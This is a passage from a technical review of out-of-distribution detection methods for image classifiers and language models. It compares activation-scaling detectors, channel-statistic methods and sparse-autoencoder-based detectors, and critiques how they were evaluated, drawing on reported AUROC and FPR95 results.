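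A detector's settings should not depend on the novel images in the final test. *Catalyst* criticizes OpenOOD for tuning on held-out novel data and instead tunes on familiar images with added noise. But researchers can also gain an advantage by choosing which version of a method to report. Hassan and colleagues combine their method with several detectors and report the best combination for each network.

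Finally, the number of layers matters, because a detector that reads several layers has more information than one that reads only the last:

| Detector | Layers it reads | How its authors chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSCALE | penultimate, for the image and an altered copy | separately for each network and benchmark |
| DAVIS | last maps before pooling | familiar images with added noise |
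| Catalyst | last maps before pooling | familiar images with added noise |
| Neuron Activation Coverage | up to four stages | familiar and novel validation images |

If Neuron Activation Coverage beats a detector that uses only the penultimate layer, this may be because it uses more stages of the network rather than because of its neuron profiles. A fair test would give both detectors the same stages.

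### ASH and SCALE

ASH and its successor SCALE change the activations before calculating the energy score, as ReAct does. They also use no separate profile for each neuron. Both start by measuring how concentrated an image's activity is:

`r = total activation / total of the activations above a percentile p`

SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r). ASH sets the activations below the percentile to zero and multiplies the rest by the same factor.

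For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and the percentile separates the two strongest from the others. A familiar image with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has r = 10/7 and a factor of 4.2. A novel image with activations of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same total, but r = 10/9 and a factor of 3.0. The novel image's logits therefore grow less, which makes it look less familiar. Swapping any two neurons' activations would leave r unchanged, so the factor depends only on the activations' strengths, not on which neurons produce them.

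The factor helps if activity is concentrated in fewer neurons for novel images than for familiar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found this pattern in the sorted profiles of an ImageNet ResNet-50 but the reverse in those of a CIFAR-10 network, so there is no general reason to expect the factor to help.

The formula also stops measuring concentration when activations can be negative. With activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2.5, the total is 0.5 and r is only 0.125, because positive and negative values cancel. The networks on which ASH and SCALE fail most clearly have no ReLU at this point. *AdaSCALE* gives these AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet, with near novelty before the slash and far novelty after it:

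| Detector | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | EfficientNetV2-L | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.2 / 84.1 | 67.3 / 84.4 | 80.8 / 87.9 | 68.6 / 84.6 | 69.8 / 82.0 | 70.3 / 85.1 |
| Energy | 64.5 / 88.1 | 68.7 / 87.2 | 77.2 / 81.1 | 59.2 / 76.3 | 59.8 / 64.0 | 69.7 / 83.3 |
| ASH | 71.3 / 94.4 | 52.3 / 92.2 | 44.8 / 41.6 | 53.2 / 52.2 | 47.6 / 43.2 | 61.1 / 74.4 |
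| SCALE | 74.2 / 95.4 | 73.7 / 92.7 | 60.1 / 62.6 | 56.2 / 72.3 | 61.5 / 66.8 | 70.4 / 84.1 |
| OptFS | 71.0 / 93.9 | 72.1 / 91.0 | 75.3 / 83.6 | 72.7 / 87.4 | 74.1 / 87.8 | 73.9 / 89.7 |
| AdaSCALE | 79.0 / 96.1 | 79.7 / 93.2 | 86.9 / 91.5 | 73.1 / 86.8 | 74.5 / 87.1 | 80.5 / 92.7 |

On ResNet-50, SCALE beats maximum softmax probability by 14 points on near novelty and 11 on far novelty. Averaged over eight networks, the two methods are almost equal on near novelty, and maximum softmax probability is slightly better on far novelty. A study that tested only ResNet-50 would therefore make SCALE look much better than it does across the eight networks.

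### AdaSCALE

AdaSCALE adjusts the percentile for each image. It makes an altered copy by shifting the 5% of pixel values that affect the prediction least, then measures how much the strongest 1% of activations change. In a ResNet-50, that 1% comes from about 20 of the 2,048 neurons. These activations change more on novel images than on familiar ones.

The method multiplies the total change by 10 and adds the sum of the copy's activations in the neurons that were in the strongest 5% on the original image. This second part tends to be higher on familiar images and keeps the first from dominating. The result is the image's instability score. The method then calculates the share F of familiar validation images whose score is no higher than the new image's, and sets the percentile to

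`p = p_min + (1 − F) · (p_max − p_min)`

Suppose the limits are 60 and 85. An image more stable than 10% of familiar ones gets a percentile of 62.5, and one more stable than 90% gets 82.5. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of r, so the more stable image gets a larger factor.

Instability is a third neuron-level signal, besides activations that are too high or missing. *AdaSCALE* reports that the change in activations is not effective by itself, but on near novelty that change alone has a higher AUROC than energy on the same ResNet-50, 72.32% compared with 64.52%. Its FPR95 is worse, at 79.81% compared with 75.32%, so which score is better depends on the metric. The measurement needs little familiar data. With 10 familiar images instead of 5,000, the full method's near AUROC fell only from 78.98% to 78.52%.

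AdaSCALE was slightly worse than OptFS on far novelty for both transformers. On Swin-B, BFAct, a variant of clipping, did better than either, with 75.3% on near novelty and 88.5% on far. On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability had a lower FPR95 than AdaSCALE on near novelty, 55.64% against 57.33%.

Separate tuning for each case favours AdaSCALE, though perhaps not by much. Fixing the lower percentile limit at 60 for every network reduced the average near-OOD AUROC from 80.50% to 79.72%, although the upper limit still varied. AdaSCALE also takes 2.9 times as long as SCALE. Altering random pixels reduces this to 1.6 times and works about equally well.

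The main comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. The omission matters most for the vision transformer, because Karmacharya and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance beat max logit on a ViT-B/16.

### DAVIS

DAVIS replaces the mean of each channel's map with either the map's maximum or the mean plus a multiple of the map's standard deviation. It then passes the new vector to an existing detector. Hassan and colleagues set the multiple to 3 for CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet, and 2 for newer ones such as Swin.

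The version with the standard deviation gave these average FPR95 figures on ImageNet:

| Network | Existing detector | Far, without DAVIS | Far, with DAVIS | Near, without DAVIS | Near, with DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | nearest neighbours | 69.14% | 37.17% | 83.39% | 58.99% |
| ConvNeXt-B | nearest neighbours | 67.21% | 39.43% | 84.09% | 70.59% |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% | 78.21% | 76.33% |

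The large improvements are on the newer networks, where the pooled mean seems to lose more useful information. DAVIS improves what each neuron contributes, but the nearest-neighbour detector still compares whole vectors, so these improvements are not evidence that a detector should judge neurons separately.

On Swin-B, DAVIS cut FPR95 on Textures from 54.54% to 17.71% but did less well on photographs of scenes. Its FPR95 on Places was 66.20%, compared with 59.95% for GEN, which uses only the class probabilities. On ConvNeXt-B, SCALE without DAVIS was better on both scene datasets. On ResNet-50, plain nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 81.19% on ImageNet-O, compared with 63.76% for DAVIS with the standard deviation.

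Hassan and colleagues also compare DAVIS with AdaSCALE's published results. DAVIS reduced FPR95 from 46.24% to 31.66% on Swin-B, but AdaSCALE was 4.52 points better on ResNet-50. DAVIS cannot be used directly on the original vision transformers, because they classify an image from a special token instead of an averaged feature map.

Hassan and colleagues leave out Mahalanobis distance because they consider its matrix inversion too much computation. But a detector needs to invert the matrix only once, which for 2,048 neurons takes about as much computation as running a ResNet-50 on a few images. They also say Mahalanobis distance gave no consistent improvement in their experiments. In Müller and Hein's tests, however, it improved consistently once they scaled each vector to length one. Showing how much DAVIS adds on transformers still requires a comparison with that version.

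### Catalyst

Catalyst uses the same channel statistics but keeps the original activations and logits. It caps each channel's mean, standard deviation or maximum at a limit c, adds the capped values over all channels and multiplies the result by an existing score:

`new score = existing score · Σ_j min(s_j, c)`

Here s_j is the chosen statistic for channel j. If two images have the same energy but one produces half as much capped activity, that image's new score is half as high.

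On far novelty, this greatly reduced FPR95:

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.50% | 57.48% |
| Energy with Catalyst, means | 24.85% | 28.42% |
| Energy with Catalyst, maxima | 16.59% | 29.89% |
| SCALE | 21.05% | 21.89% |
| ReAct | 29.76% | 30.77% |
| ReAct with Catalyst, means | 19.88% | 17.02% |
| ReAct with Catalyst, maxima | 13.19% | 17.64% |

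*Catalyst* attributes these improvements to information that pooling discards. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the maxima worked much better than the means. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, the means worked slightly better, and they are just the ordinary penultimate activations, so the gain there must come mainly from total capped activity.

That total is close to a count of active neurons when many of them reach the cap. The paper also reports a version that adds the total to the energy score instead of multiplying the two. In that version, the best cap for ResNet-50 was at or below the first percentile of activations, so almost every active neuron would reach it. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that novel images activate fewer neurons, and it shows that a simple sum can capture much of the signal without a profile for each neuron.

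Near novelty gives a different result. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the novel dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Alone | With Catalyst, means | With Catalyst, maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.17% | 71.94% | 86.28% |
| Energy | 90.14% | 89.82% | 90.38% |
| ReAct | 90.42% | 89.68% | 90.52% |
| ASH | 87.60% | 84.00% | 87.40% |
| SCALE | 88.60% | 85.47% | 88.17% |

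The maxima barely helped energy and ReAct, and the means made every detector worse. Without Catalyst, ASH and SCALE were worse than plain energy. Much of these methods' advantage on far novelty may therefore come from differences in appearance. Catalyst also helped less on SUN and Places, whose scenes produced totals similar to those of ImageNet photographs.

### Whether the detectors answer the wrong question

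Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the main problem, which is that neither feature-based nor output-based detectors test whether an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors test whether the image's features are unusual, and output-based detectors test whether the network's prediction of the label is uncertain.

A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images gives an estimate of the best possible result, though a real detector could not be trained this way. Even this classifier could not separate some novel images from familiar ones. With ImageNet-OOD as the novel dataset, its error (one minus the AUROC) was above 5% even on features from a very large vision transformer with internet-scale pretraining.

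Uncertainty about the label is also an imperfect signal of out-of-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, detectors based on the network's outputs had AUROCs of only about 60%. The same detectors performed close to chance on striped textures, because the network's confidence was as high on the textures as on familiar images.

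The argument counts against both neuron-level and whole-network scores, because both rely on the same learned features. Scoring neurons separately cannot recover a difference that the network never represented. Ambiguous labels affect output scores most directly, but they can also affect Neuron Activation Coverage because it includes the network's confidence.

Even an accurate reference profile of a neuron's activations on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee the best detection. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel values from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If these are a neuron's activations, a detector that knows the familiar distribution exactly treats values far from 0 in either direction as novel and gets an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating only high values as novel raises the AUROC to 92.1%, but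 that requires knowing the direction of the shift.

Different kinds of detector miss different changes, which is a reason to combine them. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability on the same scale and added them. The sum worked better than either alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that other detectors may do better than their linear classifier. If a neuron's activations on novel inputs fall both above and below its range on familiar ones, a linear rule on that neuron can fail where distance from its mean succeeds. Earlier layers may also contain differences between familiar and novel inputs that the penultimate layer has lost. Li and colleagues are right that no detector is guaranteed to work on every kind of novelty, but a detector can still be useful for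 the kinds that a particular system is likely to encounter.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

A detector can also miss something obvious because of its colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings. In one test, they trained networks to classify skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, then used photographs with ink as novel inputs. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions in colour, than for black ink.

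The name refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Novel inputs are usually harder to detect when they resemble the training data, but here they were easier to detect when they resembled the object the network had learned to examine.

Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts in some of the photographs to check that the photographs themselves did not cause the difference. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they darkened the heart, trained new networks and added small squares of different brightness. This let them vary the appearance of both the object the network examined and the novel mark.

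Most detectors did worse when the colour differed from the object's. The drop was larger on average for detectors that use hidden features than for those that use the outputs or penultimate layer. The hidden-feature group includes Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, as well as the neuron-level methods Neuron Activation Coverage and XOOD-M. The larger drop therefore counts against both whole-network and neuron-level methods, although a group average does not show how much each method's performance fell.

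Anthony and colleagues attribute the drop to directions in which the features of familiar images vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. A shift of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9. A profile of one neuron would have the same weakness if the neuron's activation varied widely with colour on familiar images, because its normal range would be wide.

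Removing these directions reduced the effect for several detectors that use hidden features. But Anthony and colleagues identified the directions by comparing marks with similar and dissimilar colours, so anyone using this method would need examples of such marks in advance.

One reply is that most of the tests involve covariate shift. A lesion with ink beside it is still a lesion, so a detector meant only to find new classes could reasonably accept it. This reply is weaker in medicine, where the marks can make the classifier less accurate and a hospital may want to know about them. The only tests with new classes used ink on metal nuts and pills, with 16 and 18 novel images, so they are weak evidence about new classes in general.

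### Higher scores and worse rankings

Methods such as SCALE, DAVIS and Catalyst try to widen the gap between familiar and novel images. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show why a wider average gap may not improve detection. AUROC changes only when a familiar and a novel image change places in the ranking:

`change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled`

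A pair is corrected if the familiar image was below the novel one and moves above it, and spoiled if the opposite happens. Suppose a method changes four scores like this:

| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Familiar 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Novel 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Novel 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the familiar and novel averages grows from 5 to 7.25, but the AUROC falls from 100% to 75% because the second familiar image now scores below the first novel one. Small score changes affect the AUROC only when they reorder a familiar and a novel image that were nearly tied. Hassan and colleagues' theoretical arguments for DAVIS and Catalyst show only that the average gap grows, so they do not guarantee a higher AUROC.

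Wang and Xiao tested a method that moves an image's feature vector towards stored examples of known classes. The score is the highest similarity to any class along the path, so moving the vector can never lower it. In one version, the movement followed the same class similarity that the detector used as its score. This version improved AUROC on held-out data from the source used to develop it, but consistently lowered AUROC on other benchmarks. The most similar class never changed in these tests, so a switch between classes cannot explain the lower AUROC.

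They also prove that no fixed change to a score can improve AUROC for every choice of familiar and novel data. Suppose the change reverses the order of two images. If the one that used to score higher is the only familiar image and the other is the only novel one, AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. If the change never alters an ordering, AUROC stays the same.

This result applies to both neuron-level and whole-network scores. It most weakens the argument that a method must improve detection because it raises scores for familiar inputs or lowers them for novel ones. But the proof uses distributions that each contain a single image, so it rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that improvements are unlikely on real data. ReAct, for example, lowered FPR95 on all four of its ImageNet test datasets.

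Wang and Xiao found that changes in nearly tied pairs predicted the direction of small AUROC changes better than the overall average did. A researcher could use those pairs to explain why a method succeeds on one dataset and fails on another. But finding them requires novel images, so the researcher cannot use them to predict how the method will handle an unknown kind of novelty.

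## Measuring sparse learned features in place of neurons

A reference profile is less useful for a polysemantic neuron, because a normal activation could come from any of the unrelated patterns the neuron responds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these patterns so that a detector can measure each one individually.

### Patterns spread over many neurons

The neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neuron by neuron in *Zoom In*. They propose that a network's basic units are features, which they define as directions in a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so a feature can involve many neurons and a neuron can be part of many features.

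In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how common this is in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For 1,189 concepts, including colours, materials and objects, they compared the best single channel with a weighted combination of channels. In the last convolutional layer, the combination recognized 88.1% of the concepts at least as accurately as the best channel. Most of the exceptions had very few training images. Some advantage is expected because a combination has more weights to fit, but accuracy for most kinds of concept kept improving until the combination included about 50 channels.

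They also found channels that were the best single detector for 20 or more concepts. Such concepts can be related; one channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found three neurons in a language model that each responded to many unrelated phrases, but whose summed activations almost perfectly identified "social security".

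*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons. Suppose ears change two neurons by +1 and +1, and wheels change them by +1 and −1. The first neuron responds to both ears and wheels, but the sum of the two neurons responds only to ears and their difference only to wheels. In such a case, a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder could find the features.

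### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run the familiar training images through the classifier, without changing it, and store one layer's activation vector x for each image. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a list of feature activations, usually more than the layer has neurons. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero:

`h = ReLU(TopK(W · (x − b) + c))`

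The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the features that remain:

`x̂ = b + Σ_i h_i · d_i`

Here h_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is its direction in the layer. If k = 2 and the encoder calculates 2.8, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.5 for four features, the decoder uses only the two largest and returns `b + 2.8 · d_1 + 1.1 · d_2`. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. Training uses no class labels, and nobody decides in advance what a feature should respond to.

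Some features may never be among the k highest, in which case minimizing the squared difference doesn't change them. To prevent this, *Sparsity as a Key* adds a second training goal that trains these "dead" features to rebuild the part of x that the active ones missed. Training on the last layer of a vision transformer took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

The resulting features are often more specific than neurons, but some may still respond to more than one pattern. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. A sparse autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, so the learned features depend partly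 on the training settings.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the 16 images that most activated each of about 12,000 features. Only about 16,000 of 75 million feature pairs shared any of these images, so the features differ from one another, but a single feature could still respond to several patterns. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that in language models, sparse features had less overlap between concepts than neurons did, though some sparse features were still polysemantic.

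### SAID

Karmacharya and colleagues' detector, Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection (SAID), uses one autoencoder for each of four layers. Karmacharya and colleagues chose layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 of a ViT-B/16 and layers 10, 22, 40 and 49 of a ResNet-50. After training the autoencoders on ImageNet, they averaged the feature activations of each class's training images in each layer. For a new image, SAID calculates the cosine similarity between its feature activations h and the average μ for the predicted class:

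`s = (h · μ) / (‖h‖ · ‖μ‖)`

It then averages s over the four layers, and a low result indicates novelty. The following example uses three features and a class average of 4, 3 and 0:

| Image | Feature activations | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the class | 4, 3, 0 | 1.00 |
| All features half as active | 2, 1.5, 0 | 1.00 |
| Familiar feature missing | 4, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Unexpected feature present | 4, 3, 3 | 0.86 |

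The score falls both when a familiar feature is missing and when an unexpected one appears, so we can't tell from SAID's success which of these happens on novel images. The score also misses a loss of activity that affects every feature equally.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on eight datasets of new classes, with these average results:

| Detector | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 |
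|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4% | 26.4% | 89.6% | 30.5% |
| ViM | 89.3% | 36.0% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.4% | 35.2% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 34.1% |
| Max logit | 75.3% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 40.3% |

SAID clearly leads on the vision transformer. On the ResNet-50, its AUROC is only slightly higher than ViM's and its FPR95 is worse. With the ResNet-50, it does especially badly on SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the training classes. Its AUROC on that dataset is 64.3%, compared with 72.5% for max logit.

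Three of the eight datasets show handwritten digits, clothing and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without them, the ResNet-50 averages are 84.0% for SAID and 84.3% for max logit. On the vision transformer, SAID still leads RMDS by 88.9% to 87.5%, but most of the lead comes from Textures. SAID and RMDS are nearly equal on the two near-novelty datasets, SSB-Hard and NINCO.

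### Early and late layers

The best layer for SAID depended on the dataset. In the vision transformer, SAID detected Textures and ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage) best in earlier layers, and NINCO and ImageNet-R (the set of artistic renderings) best in the last layer.

The division between early and late layers therefore doesn't match the division between covariate and semantic shift. The best layers differ between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although both show familiar classes in an unfamiliar form. This may be because noise changes small details across the whole image, while a drawing can also change an object's shape and parts.

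In a two-dimensional map of the sparse features, damaged photographs clustered by type of damage in layers 4 and 7 but largely overlapped with undamaged photographs in the last layer. That overlap helps if the goal is to detect only new classes. Including early layers makes SAID more likely to reject damaged photographs of familiar classes.

Karmacharya and colleagues weight all four layers equally. Other weightings worked better for some kinds of shift, but choosing one requires knowing which kind of shift to expect.

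### Checking what the features represent

To label the features, Karmacharya and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that most activated each one. They asked for a one-sentence description of what the feature responds to, giving "white and brown dogs" as an example answer. They then found the most active features in each layer for 200 familiar images, 200 images of new classes and 200 images with covariate shift. GPT-5.5 judged whether each feature's label fitted the image.

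Labels fitted familiar images more often than either kind of novel image, and the difference was larger in later layers. This suggests that novel images activate features learned from familiar patterns that the images don't contain. But GPT-5.5 wrote the labels using only ImageNet photographs, so few could fit a chest X-ray. The encoder also keeps up to k features with the highest positive values, even if none is a good match.

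The labels may be incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose 20 strongest examples revealed little about the many other phrases that activated it, and 25 images could be misleading in the same way. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features would at least show how often GPT-5.5 accepts a label unrelated to the image.

### More layers or sparse features

SAID uses sparse features from four layers, so its lead could come from the sparse features or from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues tried to separate these effects by adding raw activations from the same layers to other detectors. Nearest-neighbour detection improved more than SAID did, while RMDS sometimes got worse. Intermediate layers can therefore help without sparse features if the detector combines them well.

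They argue that SAID still has the higher absolute scores. But the nearest-neighbour scores they cite come from the main comparison, where that detector presumably used only the last layer. A clearer test would apply SAID's score, with the same class averages and cosine similarity, to the raw activations of the same four layers.

SAID's settings also give little support to sparsity as the explanation. In the last two of the four vision transformer layers it uses, SAID keeps 384 of 2,048 features (19%), while *Sparsity as a Key* keeps 128 of 7,680 (less than 2%). SAID's performance improved as k, the number of features kept, increased, and levelled off only above 448, so making the features sparser did not help.

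Comparing detectors that use only the last layer removes the effect of extra layers. On a ViT-B/16, *Sparsity as a Key* tested the cosine similarity between an input's sparse features and the class average, and got an average AUROC of 81.4% over the five standard datasets. SHE, which compares raw last-layer activations with the average pattern of the predicted class, got 85.9%. SHE doesn't use cosine similarity, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that sparse features improve this kind of score.

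*Sparsity as a Key* reached 87.3% with a different score. It takes the 15% of features that are most active on average for the predicted class and calculates each one's share of their total activity. The score is the KL divergence between the image's shares and the class's usual ones. A feature outside this group can affect the score only by pushing one of the group out of the top k. The detector therefore mainly detects unusual proportions among features typical of the class.

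The new method's average FPR95 of 41.0% was lower than RMDS's 43.4%, but RMDS had a slightly higher AUROC. The comparison is biased towards the new method because its developers chose the number of features and k partly based on results on the test datasets.

Mahalanobis distance on feature vectors scaled to length one is a simpler detector than SAID and does about as well. *Sparsity as a Key* reports that it averaged 88.7% over the same five datasets on the ViT-B/16, and Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, got 87.9% with their own version. SAID averaged only slightly more, 88.9%, and uses four layers instead of one. On the ResNet-50, the scaled Mahalanobis distance reached 87.0% in Shin and Kim's tests, three points above SAID.

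### Class-specific directions

Shin and Kim use sparse features to choose which directions in the last layer to measure. Two images of the same class shared only about five of their 32 active features, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared features divided by the number active in either image) of about 0.09. An individual feature is therefore often inactive on a familiar image, so its absence is weak evidence of novelty.

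To get around this, their method, PLUS, picks a fixed set of 16 features for each class, those with the highest average activation. It measures the layer's activations along those 16 directions and calculates a Mahalanobis distance using the class's own covariance matrix. PLUS then rescales the distance to match an existing detector's score and adds it to that score at half weight.

Adding PLUS improved near-novelty AUROC for all 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tested on seven networks. The gain was large for weak detectors, such as energy on the ViT-B/16, which rose from 62.4% to 73.3%. It was smaller for strong ones. To find out what caused the improvement, they replaced the 16 directions with others, using the scaled Mahalanobis distance as the existing detector:

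| Directions | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (existing detector alone) | 79.87% | 74.71% | 78.92% |
| The class's 16 most active sparse features | 81.23% | 78.22% | 80.90% |
| 16 randomly chosen sparse features | 79.34% | 74.83% | 78.00% |
| 16 random directions | 79.57% | 74.47% | 78.49% |
| Principal components of the class | 81.64% | 76.69% | 81.42% |

The directions have to suit the class, but they can come from methods other than a sparse autoencoder. Principal component analysis did slightly better than the sparse features on both transformers. The sparse features did better on the ResNet-50 and were more consistent across all seven networks.

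Shin and Kim also found that far-novel images largely failed to activate the features of their predicted class, as the Familiarity Hypothesis would predict, while near-novel images activated them much as familiar images did. Missing features may therefore explain why detectors catch obviously different images, but they are less help in detecting a new class that resembles a known one. PLUS improves near-novelty detection by checking whether the activations along those feature directions form an unusual combination for the class.

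### What the features leave out

An autoencoder trained only on activations from familiar images may have no feature for a new kind of response. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and familiar images vary only in the first two. The autoencoder learns one feature for each of those two and none for the third. A novel image with activations of 4, 1 and 3 then gets the same feature activations as a familiar one with 4, 1 and 0, and the decoder outputs 4, 1 and 0 for both. The third neuron's response shows up only in the squared reconstruction error, which is 9 for the novel image and 0 for the familiar one.

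SAID would give these two images the same score because it discards the decoder after training. *Sparsity as a Key* also leaves out the reconstruction error. ViM uses similar information when it measures how far an image's activations lie outside the main directions of those of familiar images. On the ResNet-50, ViM performed about as well as SAID.

Reconstruction error is already a common score for detecting defects in manufactured products. For example, *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains an ordinary autoencoder to rebuild clean features from noisy ones, then scores each image by the largest error anywhere in it.

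Measuring reconstruction error and feature activations on the same images would help show whether a network responds to something new or only fails to find something familiar. A large error with normal feature activations would suggest a response that the familiar features don't cover, while a small error with weak activations would suggest that familiar features are missing. The test would also need held-out familiar images, since unusual ones can be hard to reconstruct too.

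In one related case, sparse features retained most of the signal. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder with 64 features to PatchCore, which detects defects by comparing parts of an image with stored examples of normal products. Without the reconstruction error, the detector kept 96% of its original AUROC on average. This percentage overstates how much signal remained, because random guessing would still keep 51% of an AUROC of 98%. The autoencoder also reconstructed differences from normal examples instead of the layer's activations, so it could learn features for the deviations.

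*SPG* (2026), another method for finding defects, identified features that responded to cracks and missing parts in several kinds of objects. But the images used to train its autoencoder included such defects, so these features do not show how an autoencoder responds to a pattern it has never seen.

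## Looking for signals of unfamiliarity in language models

Language models are classifiers too. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token by computing a logit for every token in their vocabulary. But their training text covers so many subjects that researchers can't just pick a class it leaves out, and developers seldom publish the text, so it is hard to check what a model was trained on. Researchers therefore need a new definition of "novel", and recent studies use different ones.

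In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use difficulty as a stand-in for novelty. They compare harder problems with easier ones, long contexts with short ones, and false statements with true ones. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) add typos, which must be new to a model that has read only clean text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ask a model for facts about an athlete, film, song or city. They count the name as known if the model gets at least two facts right and unknown if it gets them all wrong, and leave out the cases in between.

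A hard problem can use only familiar words, and a misspelled question can be easy, so a result under one definition of unfamiliarity may not hold under another.

### Sparser activity on harder tasks

A transformer's residual stream holds one vector for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. Jin and colleagues record the vector of the prompt's last token after the final layer, known as the last hidden state. The model computes the next-token logits from this vector, so it corresponds to the penultimate layer of an image classifier. Each entry is one neuron, and its value can be positive or negative.

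Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest entries, ignoring sign:

`sum of squares of the largest k% of entries / sum of squares of all entries`

If ten entries all equal 1, Top-10% Energy is 10%. If one of them rises to 3, Top-10% Energy becomes 9/18, or 50%. "Sparser" here means that activity is concentrated in fewer neurons, even if none of the others is zero.

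On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems in five levels of difficulty, sparsity in Qwen2.5-7B rose with every level, with a correlation stronger than 0.89. That figure seems to describe the averages of the five levels, because the correlations across single problems are much weaker. Jin and colleagues also used DeepMath-103K, where each problem has a difficulty score from about 1 to 10:

| Model and layer | Correlation of difficulty with Top-10% Energy |
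|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 |

Even the strongest of these correlations explains only about 7% of the variation between problems. The study reports p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ for Qwen2.5-7B, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. As with the per-neuron plots of image classifiers, a clear shift in averages is little help in judging a single input.

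Length could explain some of the results. The last hidden state became sparser as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and also when Jin and colleagues added five or ten wrong options to multiple-choice questions, which makes the prompt longer as well as harder. But length can't explain all of them. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to complete a sentence about the colour of a mango's flesh after reading one of four openings:

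| Text before the question | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|
| A true fact about bananas | 67.2% |
| A true fact about Canada | 67.7% |
| A false fact about bananas | 69.4% |
| A single random word | 82.0% |

The random word is the shortest opening, yet it had by far the largest effect. The false fact is as long as the true one about bananas, and its effect was small. In this test, a strange format therefore seems to matter more than a conflict with what the model learned in training.

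### Whether familiarity makes activity denser

Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how training proceeds. They trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts linked by logical rules, then tested them on facts from training and on new facts that followed from the rules. In the largest network, with 1.34 billion parameters, Top-5% Energy rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% during the first 1,300 steps, then fell back to 27.8% by step 5,000. They argue that the network first relies on a few strong neurons and later spreads what it has learned over many, and that activations for unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because the network never completes the second phase for them.

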